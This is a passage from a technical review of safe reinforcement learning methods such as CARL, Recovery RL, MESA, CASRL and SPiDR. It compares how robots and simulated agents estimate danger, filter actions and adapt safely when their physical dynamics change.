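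Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that SQRL's policies stay within the risk limit throughout training, but under assumptions that they do not make in their experiments. The critic must be exact, its training data must cover every state and action that the agent meets later, and every safe state must have a safe action. They also assume that any step that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the limit, which excludes steps with a small risk of immediate failure. The assumption about coverage would probably fail almost as soon as the agent started driving an unfamiliar car.

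### Handing over control

*Recovery RL* divides the work between two policies. A task policy maximises reward and ignores safety, and a recovery policy minimises the critic's estimate. At each step, the task policy proposes an action $a_t^{\text{task}}$, and the agent executes

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon_{\text{risk}},\\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

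The critic trains on the behaviour of the two policies together, so its estimate of danger near a wall accounts for the recovery policy's interventions. If those interventions become less effective, for example because the brakes have worn, the estimate will be too low until the critic has learned from new data.

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the researchers store the result under the action that the task policy proposed. Suppose the task policy proposes a left turn towards a wall and the recovery policy steers right instead. If the agent stored the result under "right", the task policy would never learn what happens when it proposes "left", and it might keep proposing it. When the researchers left out this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

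Their experiments help separate the effect of learning to estimate danger from the effect of how the agent uses that estimate. Four of the rival methods use the same critic, pretrained on the same recorded violations, but combine its estimate with the reward in a single objective. One of them, SQRL, also filters actions. The researchers compared the methods by the number of successes per violation, adding 1 to both counts. On six simulated tasks, the two-policy agent scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it scored three times as high, though each method had only three runs. In a task where a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others, the penalty-based rivals were also fairly sensitive to λ, while the two-policy agent kept violations low over a range of limits.

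The switch may not account for all of this advantage. The researchers built two recovery policies, an ordinary learned policy and one that plans with PETS to minimise the critic's estimate. On the navigation tasks, both versions clearly outperformed the competing methods, which supports the case for a switch. On the block tasks, the version with the learned policy did much worse than the one that plans, so planning may account for much of the gain there. The researchers suspect that planning makes up for errors in the critic. If so, the model's predictions of the next few steps work well with the critic's estimate of where those steps lead.

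The researchers pretrained the critic on 20,000 recorded transitions for the block task, but 1,000 would have been enough. Without any pretraining, the agent did much worse. In MESA, Luo and colleagues use the same switch with a critic trained across several environments.

A model can also trigger the switch. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains an ensemble of networks to imitate a human overseer who blocks dangerous actions. Before each action, its system, MBHI, simulates several steps of its current policy. If the predicted danger at any step exceeds a threshold, a planner takes over. MBHI also subtracts the predicted danger from the reward that trains the policy, weighting it more heavily close to the unsafe region.

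MBHI takes the maximum danger over the steps, whereas CARL takes the sum. The sum can overstate the chance of a failure, but the maximum can understate it when many small risks add up. If five independent steps each have a danger of 0.2, a failure is more likely than not, but the maximum is only 0.2, so a switch with a threshold of 0.3 would not trigger.

### A filter that adjusts the action

A switch replaces the whole action even when a small correction would be enough. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, which trains a filter to change the proposed action only as much as necessary. In each state, the filter draws a straight boundary through the space of possible actions, and the agent executes the allowed action closest to the one its policy proposed. For example, suppose the only action is a push between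 −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), and the policy proposes −0.3. If the filter allows pushes of 0.5 or more, the agent pushes at 0.5. If it allows everything above −0.8, the agent pushes at −0.3 as proposed.

Dyna-SAuR trains this filter entirely inside a learned model, so the filter's mistakes during training do no harm. The model is an ensemble, and the filter must avoid both failures and regions where the ensemble is too uncertain.

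1. The system trains the model on an initial set of real data.
2. It trains the filter on simulated runs. Each step inside the safe and certain region earns 1 point, and leaving the region ends the run and costs $1/(1-\gamma)$ points, or 100 with γ = 0.99. A small extra term discourages boundaries that are stricter than they need to be.
3. When the filter passes a test in the model, the system trains the control policy behind it, partly in the real environment.
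4. It adds the new data and starts again. A better model has a larger certain region, so the next filter can allow more.

The filter thus learns from a penalty, but the objective it trains on contains no task reward that could outweigh the penalty.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that must carry its pole to a goal at the edge of the permitted range, and on a simulated two-legged walker. It had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with, including a Lagrangian method and an earlier filter of the same kind. On the cart, it failed at most once per run. It earned the most reward of the safe methods on the cart and matched the Lagrangian method on the walker, but a model-based agent with no safety mechanism earned more on both. The failure counts exclude the initial data, and the Lagrangian method and the earlier filter had the same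 number of uncounted interactions.

On the walker, the reward was good early on but then stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues conclude that the certain region is hard to expand when the state has many dimensions (17 here). Inside the region it treats as certain, the filter is only as reliable as the model. Dyna-SAuR trains and acts in a single environment. If it were trained on records pooled from many cars, its networks might all predict the behaviour of an average car, and the filter would then treat a very different car as well understood.

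Other filters need more information beforehand. According to Eisele and colleagues, filters based on reachability analysis or control barrier functions, two techniques from control theory, generally require a model of the dynamics or a known set of states from which the system can stay safe.

### Labels, errors and rejected plans

A separate estimate of danger needs information that a reward-only method does not. CARL (State), Recovery RL and SQRL need a safety label for each recorded state. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that this requirement is modest, because noticing that a robot has fallen is much easier than specifying in advance which movements lead to a fall. MBHI can instead learn from a person's decisions, but someone has to watch the robot and step in.

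Errors in the danger estimate can do more harm than the average error rate suggests, because a planner searches for plans that look good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 400 candidate plans would hit the kerb and the danger predictor catches 95 of them. If cutting the corner earns more reward than going round it, the planner will pick one of the five dangerous plans that the predictor missed. CARL's search then draws new candidates close to the best-scoring ones, so it may find more plans with the same error. Neither a limit nor a very large λ protects against this, because both act only on the danger that the model predicts.

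If the estimate of danger is too high everywhere, a strict limit rejects every plan, so the designer has to choose a fallback. CARL and SQRL both take the option with the lowest estimated danger. On SQRL's robots, this typically steadied the robot but kept it from collecting much reward for the rest of the episode. Stopping isn't always a safe fallback, because in the cart-pole task the pole falls if the cart stands still.

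A recovery policy is meant for this situation, but it can fail too. In most of the tasks in *Recovery RL*, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had usually detected the danger but the recovery policy could not avoid it. The researchers suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the critic's warning could be used to call a human supervisor. This would help only if the warning came early enough for the person to react.

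## How the two choices compare when the environment changes

Zhang and colleagues compared the two choices in the 2020 CARL paper. CARL (Reward) ranks plans by their worst outcomes, while CARL (State) subtracts a penalty for predicted danger. The researchers tested both on pole balancing, driving, the half-cheetah and ball handling, repeating each experiment with ten random seeds.

The most informative baseline is a plain fine-tuning agent. It practises in the same source environments and keeps training its model in the target environment, but always picks the plan with the highest mean reward. The three agents differ mainly in how they score plans, though CARL (State) also learns from safety labels.

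The other two baselines learn a policy directly, without planning. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains the agent alongside an adversary that disturbs it, for example by pushing the pole or the half-cheetah's feet. PPO-MAML, a form of meta-learning, learns starting weights from which a policy can adapt to a new environment in a few updates. Both needed far more practice than CARL to train well, so Zhang and colleagues gave them several times as much.

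| Method | Practice episodes, pole balancing | Practice episodes, half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| CARL, both versions | 50 | 100 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 50 | 100 |
| RARL, two budgets | 100 and 1,000 | 200 and 2,000 |
| PPO-MAML | 75,000 | 150,000 |

PPO-MAML didn't train stably on the driving or ball tasks, and RARL could not learn the ball task, so the comparison on the ball task covers only the three planners.

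Zhang and colleagues report the number of failures during adaptation and the highest reward in any episode so far, averaged over the seeds. The second measure cannot fall as an agent gets more attempts, so a rising curve is weak evidence that the agent is adapting. The failure totals are also hard to convert into rates. The main text describes ten adaptation episodes for every task except ball handling, but an appendix caption for the pole and driving tasks describes six rounds of five evaluation runs, with the first round before adaptation begins.

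### Results by distance from the practice range

Caution did not help much inside the practice range. With familiar poles and cars, CARL (State) did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, which earned high rewards with few failures. With balls of a familiar size, CARL (Reward) earned about as much as fine-tuning but dropped them more often.

Further from the practice range, CARL (State) performed best. Fine-tuning earned much less reward on longer poles and hit the road edge more often with wider cars. At a car width of 0.20, every other method collided in nearly every episode, while CARL (State) collided much less often, and less as adaptation went on. It was also the only method to complete the turn in this car, sometimes by swinging extremely wide and backing up first. RARL with 20 times the practice was competitive with both versions of CARL on the pole and driving tasks, but it fell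 behind at the targets furthest from the practice range.

The half-cheetah had only one target environment, with the front foot disabled. After ten adaptation episodes, CARL (State) reached a reward of about 1,400, with the fewest failures of any method. Fine-tuning and the larger version of RARL reached nearly 1,200, although RARL failed in every episode. CARL (Reward) reached only 750, considerably less than fine-tuning, which uses no caution.

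On the ball task, CARL (State) earned more reward than fine-tuning at five of the six target sizes and dropped fewer balls at all six. CARL (Reward) earned less reward than fine-tuning outside the practice range and dropped more balls at every size. The gap between CARL (Reward) and fine-tuning may have been small for the largest balls, because Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly there.

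With poles of length 1.5 or more, nearly every method failed in every episode. CARL (State) kept the pole up longer and so earned more reward. At a length of 2.5, both versions of CARL reached a best reward above 70, while the other methods hardly improved. Agents that balance the pole for a whole episode earn nearly 200, so even the cautious agents earned only about a third of that. A higher reward here means that the agent failed later, which would still damage real equipment.

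### Why the tasks gave different results

The CARL paper offers little explanation for these differences, but the way each task defines reward and failure suggests some.

The half-cheetah earns reward by running forward, and touching the floor with its head does not directly lower that reward. In the target environment, contact ends the episode, so the robot loses any later reward. But source episodes continue after contact, and the planner sums ten steps of predicted reward as if the run would continue. CARL (Reward) therefore does little to discourage falls. It also penalizes plans with uncertain rewards, and running fast with a dead joint is probably less predictable than running slowly. This would explain why CARL (Reward) did worse than the ordinary planner. It would also fit with its reward rising a lot from a very low start, since new data make the predictions less uncertain.

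CARL (Reward) dropped the most balls in the ball task, even though the large penalty for a drop might be expected to help it. The penalty affects a plan's score only if the motion model predicts the drop, whereas the danger predictor can learn directly which movements tend to end in one. The motion model makes point predictions and was trained on nearly identical balls, so its simulated futures may hardly differ, and the worst half of them would then add little information about danger. That could explain why CARL (Reward) gained nothing from its caution, but not why it dropped more balls than the ordinary planner.

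In the driving task, CARL (State) received more reward than the other methods from the start of adaptation, even though some source labels are wrong for a wide car and it had little data from the new car. The rise in predicted danger near the edge seems to have kept the car far enough away from it in at least some episodes. The extrapolation works because the unsafe region grows inwards from an edge where the predictor already predicts danger. If the new environment had a hazard in the middle of the road, the predictor would have no basis for predicting danger around it.

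The labels for the pole stay valid at any length, because a pole below the cart is always a failure. The hard part is predicting and controlling the motion. The cart has to travel a distance roughly proportional to the pole's length to get back under a tilted pole, so a pole of 2.5 needs about three times as much rail as a pole of 0.8 at the same tilt. Zhang and colleagues saw the cautious agent use much more of the rail, which lowered the risk of dropping the pole but raised the risk of running off the end. If every candidate plan is predicted to fail, CARL (State) favours the one that fails last, which matches the delayed failures in the experiment.

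### How much caution each version uses

The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the kind and amount of caution. With κ at 50, CARL (Reward) can still accept a moderate risk if the reward is good, while in CARL (State) a single "unsafe" vote outweighs any likely reward. Some of CARL (State)'s advantage far from the practice range may therefore come from being stricter, and a stricter CARL (Reward) might have closed part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues tried three values of β, the threshold for an "unsafe" vote, but report results for only one value of κ.

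The test of β shows that a stricter setting doesn't always prevent failures. The strictest value, 0.25, produced the driving agent that often refused to turn and sometimes hit other parts of the road edge instead. On the half-cheetah, the same value earned more reward at first with a similar number of head contacts, so the contacts came later in each episode. The two less strict values earned more by the end.

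A student project later used slightly modified CARL code to vary κ (30, 50 and 70) and the penalty weight λ (0.5, 1 and 2 times its original value) on the pole task. It pretrained one agent and ran each setting once per pole length.

| Pole length | CARL (Reward) | CARL (State) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Failed in the first round at every κ, and also in the second at 30 and 70 | At most one failure, and none with λ doubled |
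| 1.5 | Failed in every round, except the last at κ = 70; this setting's best reward was above 190 | Failed in every round; best reward about 123 |
| 2.0 | Failed in every round, with low rewards | Failed in every round, with low rewards |

The text of the CARL paper describes CARL (State) as doing relatively better than CARL (Reward) as targets move away from the practice range. This includes the pole task, where it describes CARL (State) as holding off failure for longer at lengths of 1.5 and above. At 2.5, it puts both versions above 70 without saying which was better. The write-up concludes instead that CARL (Reward) is safer far from the practice range, and wrongly says that the CARL paper found the same.

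The replication's evidence for the claim is also weak. Beyond a length of 1.0, failures differed in only one round, when one run with κ = 70 kept the pole up. That run's reward of more than 190 is more interesting because it came from a stricter setting than Zhang and colleagues used, but the result would have to hold across several seeds.

The results for λ give some idea of how much single runs can vary by chance. In the code, each step that the model predicts to be unsafe adds a penalty of 10,000 points to one simulated future. Averaged over 20 futures, that is 500 points, while a plan of 25 steps can earn only about 25 points of reward. Halving λ still leaves a penalty of 250 points, ten times the possible reward. The planner uses scores only to rank plans, so switching between the three values of λ should have had little effect on its choices. The differences between their results are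 probably mostly noise, although the write-up attributes them to caution. The differences between values of κ could be noise too.

### Testing a separate limit

Both versions of CARL rank plans by a single score, and neither rejects plans that exceed a chosen level of danger. The experiments therefore cannot show how such a limit would compare with either score.

A limit probably matters more in a new environment. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes reward shaping as a soft mechanism. Unless something else enforces the constraint, the agent can still violate it, particularly early in exploration or when conditions differ from those in training.

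No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to rerun CARL's two scores in new dynamics or compare them with a hard limit. The closest work is by Kwon and colleagues on adaptive shielding, which tested a safety term in the training objective, a separate shield, and both together. The safety term lowers the estimated value of actions that lead to high long-run costs. The shield predicts the next state for several candidate actions, subtracts an allowance for prediction error from the predicted safety, and rejects any action with no safety margin left. If it rejects all of them, the agent takes the safest one.

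Two simulated robots trained on four tasks, with gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varying between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used values between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and added more obstacles. The combined method consistently achieved high reward with few violations. The safety term and the shield also did well on their own, but less consistently. Some of the six existing methods had few violations but low rewards, and the others gave very uneven results, even though the existing methods received the true values of the hidden parameters and the new ones had to infer them.

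The shield made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to run, depending on the robot and task. It computes safety from a known function, such as the distance to an obstacle, so it avoids the problem CARL's danger predictor has when its labels no longer apply. The results favour using both approaches, but they come from only three seeds, and the extra obstacles make it hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from the new dynamics.

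*SafeDojo* compares methods under a different kind of change, with obstacles in new places but the same dynamics. Its tables report average rates of safe success for methods including two that train only on reward and two that also limit a separate cost.

| Methods | Layouts like those in training | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free: PPO (reward only) | 39.9% | 43.3% |
| Model-free: SafeVLA (cost limit) | 45.0% | 49.5% |
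| World model: WMPO (reward only) | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| World model: SafeDojo (cost limit) | 53.3% | 49.6% |

The methods with a cost limit did better in both settings, though SafeDojo's lead over WMPO fell from about 8 percentage points to 3.5 on new layouts. Part of the benefit may come from the tasks themselves. The researchers note that collisions can block the arm, loosen its grip or move the target object, so avoiding them also helps the robot finish. The reward-only methods have no penalty for collisions, so the table doesn't show how well they would have done with a well-chosen one.

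SafeDojo's results on a single training task also suggest that the amount of caution can matter more than the mechanism. SafeDojo adjusts its safety weight during training, but keeping the weight fixed only changed safe success from 48% to 46%. Changing the starting weight had a much larger effect, with 38% at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

Other recent work compares these designs without focusing on changed dynamics. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), the reward includes a safety signal based on an estimate of whether the agent can still stay safe. Shaping the reward with the cost alone gave higher returns, but the agent consistently broke its limit. Replacing the estimate with a standard discounted cost gave lower returns and more violations. The quality of the safety signal can therefore matter a good deal even when it is used in the same part of the system.

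Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *FAITH* for keeping safety out of the task objective, because when one policy learns both, an update that improves performance can undo one that improves safety. Their system trains a separate filter to correct unsafe actions, and the task policy learns from reward alone while the filter is running. On a simple motion task and a Safety Gym navigation task, the system earned the most reward of the methods that had no violations when started from states where safety was possible. With the filter, a simulated humanoid kept clear of a person 99.95% of the time while walking and earned 97% of the reward it earned without the filter.

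FAITH also handles situations in which no available action is safe, which CARL's pole agent may have faced. Its filter then reduces the worst harm it predicts. For example, when a push is too strong for the humanoid to recover from, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the person. CARL's labels treat all failures as equally bad, so its planner cannot choose a less harmful one. FAITH's policies also ran on a physical humanoid, but the evidence from those runs is qualitative.

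A separate limit can still fail in a new environment if the cost estimate is too low. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for policies that train in many varied simulators and then run on a real robot without further learning. The usual approach limits the average cost across the simulators. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 1 and a policy has a cost of 0 in half of the simulators and 2 in the other half. The policy meets the limit on average, but if the real robot behaves like the second half, the policy's cost is twice the limit.

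SPiDR adds a charge for uncertainty to the cost before applying the limit:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + k\,v(s,a),$$

where $c$ is the ordinary cost, $v$ measures how much the simulators disagree about the next state, and $k$ sets the size of the charge. The simulators have different physical settings, so their disagreement directly reflects what the designer doesn't know about the robot. In the earlier example where half the cars move 2 cm and half move 4 cm, simulators of the two kinds would disagree, while networks trained on the pooled data would all predict 3 cm.

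As and colleagues prove that the policy stays within its safety limit on the real robot if the penalty is large enough to cover the gap between the simulators and reality. A designer can't measure that gap without data from the robot, so the guarantee depends on how well the simulators' disagreement estimates it. In tests on two physical robots, SPiDR met its safety constraints without any training on those robots. The penalty can also make an agent avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation, as CARL's most cautious car avoided the turn.

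## Adapting to the new environment

SPiDR's policies stop learning once they are deployed, so they stay equally cautious however long the robot runs. An agent that keeps learning can reduce its uncertainty by observing the environment it is in. According to *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), doing this safely requires the agent to recover its performance quickly after the environment changes and to respect its safety constraints while it is still adjusting. The constraints may also need to change, because limits chosen at design time can be unsafe or needlessly strict in the new environment.

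CARL retrains its networks on a mixture of old and new data. CASRL keeps its weights fixed during an episode and uses the last few steps to infer what has changed. MESA trains a safety critic in advance so that a small target dataset is enough to correct it.

### Retraining on old and new data together

CARL enters the target environment with its trained networks and its full source dataset. It adds the outcome of each cautious action to this dataset and keeps training the networks on the combined source and target data.

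Zhang and colleagues keep the source data because they found that it stabilises adaptation. If the networks trained only on a few hundred steps from a single car, they could forget much of what they learned from other cars. But the source records also dilute the new ones. If 51 source episodes of pole balancing last 200 steps each and ten target episodes last 70 steps each, the target environment supplies 700 of 10,900 records, or about 6%.

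This matters because the networks' inputs don't identify the environment a record comes from. In the earlier invented example, half of the practice cars move 2 cm sideways per step and half move 4 cm, so the networks predict 3 cm. If the target car moves 5 cm and supplies 6% of the records for that situation, the prediction with the lowest loss rises only to about 3.1 cm. The predicted spread grows slightly, whereas Zhang and colleagues expect predictions to narrow as the model improves.

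The predictions can improve faster in states that the target car reaches but the practice cars seldom visited, because most of the records there are new. Something like this probably happened in the driving task, where CARL (State) hit the road edge less often as it adapted. Giving target records more weight would speed up learning elsewhere but also bring back some of the instability that the source data are meant to prevent.

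CARL's caution settings, κ, λ and β, stay fixed across all target episodes, so the agent becomes bolder only if its predictions change.

### Whether the danger predictor learns too

It is unclear whether CARL also updates its danger predictor. The adaptation pseudocode retrains only the dynamics model $f$, and the write-up of the student replication describes the danger predictor $g$ as frozen. But the CARL paper's appendix describes both as outputs of the same networks, so retraining $f$ would also change the danger probabilities. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether target records carry safety labels, though labelling them would require no extra work, since every failure ends the episode.

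For pole balancing, freezing the predictor probably does little harm, because the source labels stay valid for a pole of any length. In the driving task, some source labels are wrong for a wide car. If the car crashes at one of these positions, a frozen predictor will still rate that position as safe as before in the next episode, because the new records only improve the forecast of where the car will go.

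An updated predictor would learn about such a position slowly. Suppose the dataset contains 20 source records of it, all labelled safe. Each crash ends the episode, so it adds only one unsafe record. The observed frequency of failure is 1 in 21 after the first crash and passes the voting threshold of 0.5 only after the twenty-first, but ten adaptation episodes allow at most ten crashes. The networks also generalise from nearby positions, so they may learn faster than this.

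### Inferring the change from recent steps

A person in a rental car doesn't need hundreds of new examples to notice that the brakes are weak. CASRL tries to make a similar inference by conditioning its predictions on the transitions of the current episode. It splits the forecast of the next state into two parts:

$$s' = s'_h + s'_e, \qquad s'_h \sim h(\cdot\mid s,a), \qquad s'_e \sim e(\cdot\mid s,a,C).$$

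The prior model $h$ comes from the practice environment and gives the same forecast in every episode. Chen and colleagues note that a designer could also derive $h$ from the equations of motion. The correction $e$ also depends on the context $C$, which contains the states, actions and next states recorded so far in the episode.

CASRL computes the correction with an attentive neural process, a type of network that makes predictions from a handful of examples.

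1. An encoder turns each transition in the context into a vector. Attention layers let the vectors influence one another, and the encoder averages them into a summary $l_C$. Because of the averaging, the context can have any length and its order doesn't matter.
2. From the summary, the network produces a bell curve over a code $z$ of eight numbers. This code is the network's own description of the hidden parameter, and a wide curve means that the context leaves it uncertain.
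3. A decoder combines the code with the current state and the planned action, and predicts the correction.

With $x$ for the state and action and $y$ for the quantity to predict, this amounts to

$$e(y\mid x,C) = \int p(y\mid x,z)\,q(z\mid l_C)\,dz.$$

The integral averages the decoder's predictions over all possible codes, giving more weight to codes that fit the context better. With the two types of car, a single recorded step of 4 cm would make the codes for a 2 cm car implausible and move the forecast from 3 cm towards 4 cm, without requiring any change to the network's weights.

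To learn this skill, the network sees two sets of records from the same environment, a context set and a target set $T$ that it must predict. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid l_T)}\big[\log p(y_T\mid x_T,z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid l_T)\,\|\,q(z\mid l_C)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalizes the difference between the code inferred from the target set and the code inferred from the context. To keep this penalty small, the network has to infer similar codes from different samples of the same environment.

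After each episode, CASRL retrains the correction model on all the data so far, and the simulator then draws a new set of masses and lengths. Retraining improves the agent's ability to infer, but the agent adapts to a particular pole through inference alone.

The planner's use of the code also has a weakness. The published algorithm draws a new correction for each particle at every simulated step. While the context is short, a particle can behave like a 2 cm car at one step and a 4 cm car at the next, so the uncertainty averages out over the plan, as it does in PETS when particles switch networks. Drawing one code per particle and keeping it for the whole plan would avoid this.

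### How well CASRL's inference worked

Chen and colleagues compared CASRL with PETS, PCPO (a model-free method that enforces constraints), and a dynamics model trained with MAML, the meta-learning method used in PPO-MAML. They ran each experiment with ten seeds and reported the results as curves and heatmaps.

In most settings PETS performed best early on, then stopped improving because it could not identify the current pole or patient. CASRL earned more reward than the MAML model and broke the safety limits less often, especially on the feeding robot. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the MAML model retrains a large network at every step, which can be unstable, and doesn't estimate its own uncertainty. As reported earlier, adding the prior-model check reduced violations and lowered reward only slightly.

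The feeding robot's violation rate jumped early in training, once the robot had learned to control its arm well enough to touch the patient. The low rate at the very start is therefore not evidence of caution. On the cart-pole, most of the violations that remained after training occurred at the corners of the tested range, where the masses and length were furthest from their practice values.

The final tests used the same ranges of masses, lengths and head movements as the adaptive training, so they show that CASRL can identify an unfamiliar combination within the ranges it trained on. CARL's hardest targets lie well outside its practice range, and an encoder might infer a precise but wrong code for such a pole.

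### Preparing a critic for quick correction

MESA switches between a task policy and a recovery policy, as *Recovery RL* does, but trains the safety critic differently. Training on pooled data makes a critic as accurate as possible on average across the source environments. MESA instead trains the critic so that it becomes accurate after a little further training in any one of them. It applies MAML to the critic's weights $\psi$, with $L$ as the critic's prediction error. Each iteration draws five source datasets and makes two kinds of update.

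1. In the inner update, MESA takes one trial step from the current weights for each dataset $D_j$:

$$\psi'_j = \psi - \alpha_1 \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_j).$$

2. In the outer update, it measures how well the corrected weights $\psi'_j$ do on their own datasets, and changes the original weights to reduce the total error:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \alpha_2 \sum_j \nabla_\psi L(\psi'_j, D_j).$$

For example, suppose a critic has a single weight $\psi$, and its error is $\tfrac12\psi^2$ in one environment and $2(\psi-1)^2$ in another. With an inner step size of 0.2, pooling the data gives a starting weight of 0.8, while MAML gives 0.2.

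| Starting weight | Total error before adapting | Total error after one step in each environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (pooled data) | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 (MAML) | 1.30 | 0.06 |

The error in the second environment changes steeply with the weight, so one gradient step corrects most of it. This lets MAML start close to the best weight for the first environment, where learning is slow. But before the critic adapts, MAML's starting weight is the worse of the two, so the target data are essential for safety.

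MESA takes 500 gradient steps on the target dataset, or 100 in the navigation tasks, although the inner update prepares the critic for only one step. These steps use recorded data, so they cause no further failures. MESA does not prepare the recovery policy this way and trains it with ordinary gradient steps. The agent then starts learning its task, while MESA keeps updating both the critic and the recovery policy.

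In most tasks, the recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk exceeds 0.1, with a discount factor of 0.8. At these settings, an accurate critic flags a crash that is certain to happen up to ten steps ahead. The Ant's limit is 0.3, which shortens the warning to five steps.

Luo and colleagues expect the critic to overestimate danger at first, then lower its estimates as it learns about the policy the agent is following. The overestimate is more likely to come from how the source data was collected, by policies that made no effort to avoid failure, than from the small share of violations in it. SQRL's designers raised the same problem. Overestimating danger protects the agent early on, but it also makes the recovery policy interrupt more often.

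### MESA's results on five tasks

The most useful comparison is with a critic that trains on the pooled source data and then on the same target dataset, because it isolates the effect of meta-learning. Recovery RL, another baseline, trains its critic only on the target dataset. Luo and colleagues ran five seeds and counted violations during online learning. They report that MESA cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods while earning similar rewards.

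The gains were largest on the half-cheetah and the Ant, where the movements needed differ considerably depending on which joint is dead. In the two navigation tasks, MESA had only slightly fewer violations than the pooled critic, and in pole balancing the methods performed similarly. Luo and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour hardly changes between the navigation environments, particularly in the second task, so pooling the data works well enough.

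The researchers also tested the half-cheetah with joints that kept between 50% and 95% of their power, after training only with joints that had no power. MESA had fewer violations and earned more reward than the pooled critic. They describe this as a larger change in dynamics, but a robot whose joint keeps 95% of its power is close to an undamaged one, so it may also be easier to control.

In the maze with moving gaps, MESA's critic learned the locations of the new gaps in fewer gradient steps than the pooled critic, which suggests that a critic can adapt when unsafe states move. It could adapt because the target dataset contains labels from the new maze. However, this demonstration plotted estimated risk and did not count violations.

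CARL did best on the first navigation task but made little progress on the second, the half-cheetah or the Ant. Its few violations on the two robots are weak evidence of safety because it hardly advanced. Luo and colleagues blame its planning algorithm for the lack of progress. But CARL had earned the most reward on the half-cheetah in its own tests, which lasted only ten target episodes. MESA's online phase runs until the policy converges, so model-free agents may have had time to overtake CARL.

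The comparison of violation counts with CARL is also biased towards MESA, because the counts leave out the failures in the target dataset. Even the smallest dataset that worked well on the half-cheetah, a quarter of the original, would contain about 600 unsafe transitions. If these came from 30 separate falls, for example, MESA would have to prevent more than 30 falls during online learning to reduce the total for an operator who had to collect the data. The comparisons with Recovery RL and the pooled critic are fairer, since both use the same target data as MESA.

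Earlier methods transferred safety knowledge too. *Recovery RL* and SQRL transfer critics that assume the dynamics stay the same. Luo and colleagues also cite a method that meta-learns a single safety filter to protect policies as they adapt to different tasks. A fixed filter can misestimate the risk when a robot's dynamics have changed, so MESA adapts the risk estimate.

### Relaxing caution as the estimate improves

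More recent methods often infer a description of the environment from experience, as CASRL does. Some store this information in the internal state of a recurrent network, so the agent adapts in context, without changing its weights. Others compute an explicit code. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) uses such a code and also adjusts how cautious the agent is according to how much it has observed.

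Their encoder turns each recorded transition into a Gaussian over the code and multiplies the Gaussians. If they all have the same variance, the product of $N$ of them has $1/N$ of that variance, so the estimate becomes more precise as data arrive. But consecutive transitions often carry much the same information, so the product can be narrower than it should be.

The method is model-free. It learns critics that predict the whole distribution of future reward and cost. When choosing actions, the agent estimates cost as

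$$Q_c^{\eta}(s,a,z) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim U([\eta,1])}\big[Z_c(s,a,z;\tau)\big],$$

where $Z_c(s,a,z;\tau)$ is the cost at quantile $\tau$. This is a tail average of the cost, which covers all outcomes with η = 0 and only the worst fifth with η = 0.8. The agent begins with a high η and lowers it as it collects data.

To decide how fast to lower η, Han and Feng derive a bound on the cost of the policy without extra caution:

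$$\text{expected cost} \le d + L_c\,\epsilon(N).$$

Here $d$ is the cost limit, $\epsilon(N)$ is the average error of the code after $N$ transitions, and $L_c$ is the most that cost can change per unit of error. If $d$ is 10, $L_c$ is 4 and the error is 0.5, the cost could reach 12, so the agent needs an η that lowers it by at least 2. The designer estimates all these relationships in simulation, so the reliability of the safety margin depends on how accurate the simulators are. The theory also assumes that the real environment lies within the range of the training environments. It guarantees a safe η only after some minimum number of transitions.

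The researchers trained on 2,048 simulated environments and tested on 64 new simulated ones. In PointGoal2, a robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and in the driving task, an automated car follows one driven by a person. Each cell shows reward, then cost.

| Method | PointGoal2 (cost limit 10) | Driving (cost limit 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 49.6 / 8.9 | 365 / 16.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 / 11.2 | 280 / 18.5 |
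| Domain randomisation | 83.2 / 35.9 | 405 / 21.6 |
| Training against disturbed observations | 12.9 / 24.1 | 366 / 27.8 |
| Training in one standard environment | 91.4 / 29.6 | 284 / 31.0 |

Only Han and Feng's method stayed within both limits. Its advantage in reward over SPiDR is less certain, particularly in driving, where the standard deviations are 161 and 200. SPiDR also uses no data from the test environment.

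When the researchers switched off the changing caution level in PointGoal2, the cost exceeded the limit at first, then fell as the agent collected data. When they left it on, the cost stayed below the limit throughout, including in tests with mild, medium and large differences from the training conditions. This is the clearest evidence among these methods that extra caution is most useful early in adaptation. The tests cover only environments that stay fixed after deployment, and Han and Feng leave continuously changing ones to future work.

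### Forecasting the next environment

If conditions follow a pattern, an agent could prepare for the next change. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tests this idea in a driving simulator where properties such as traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers can change between episodes.

1. An encoder infers a code for the current episode from its first few transitions.
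2. A second network predicts the codes of at least the next ten episodes from the sequence so far.
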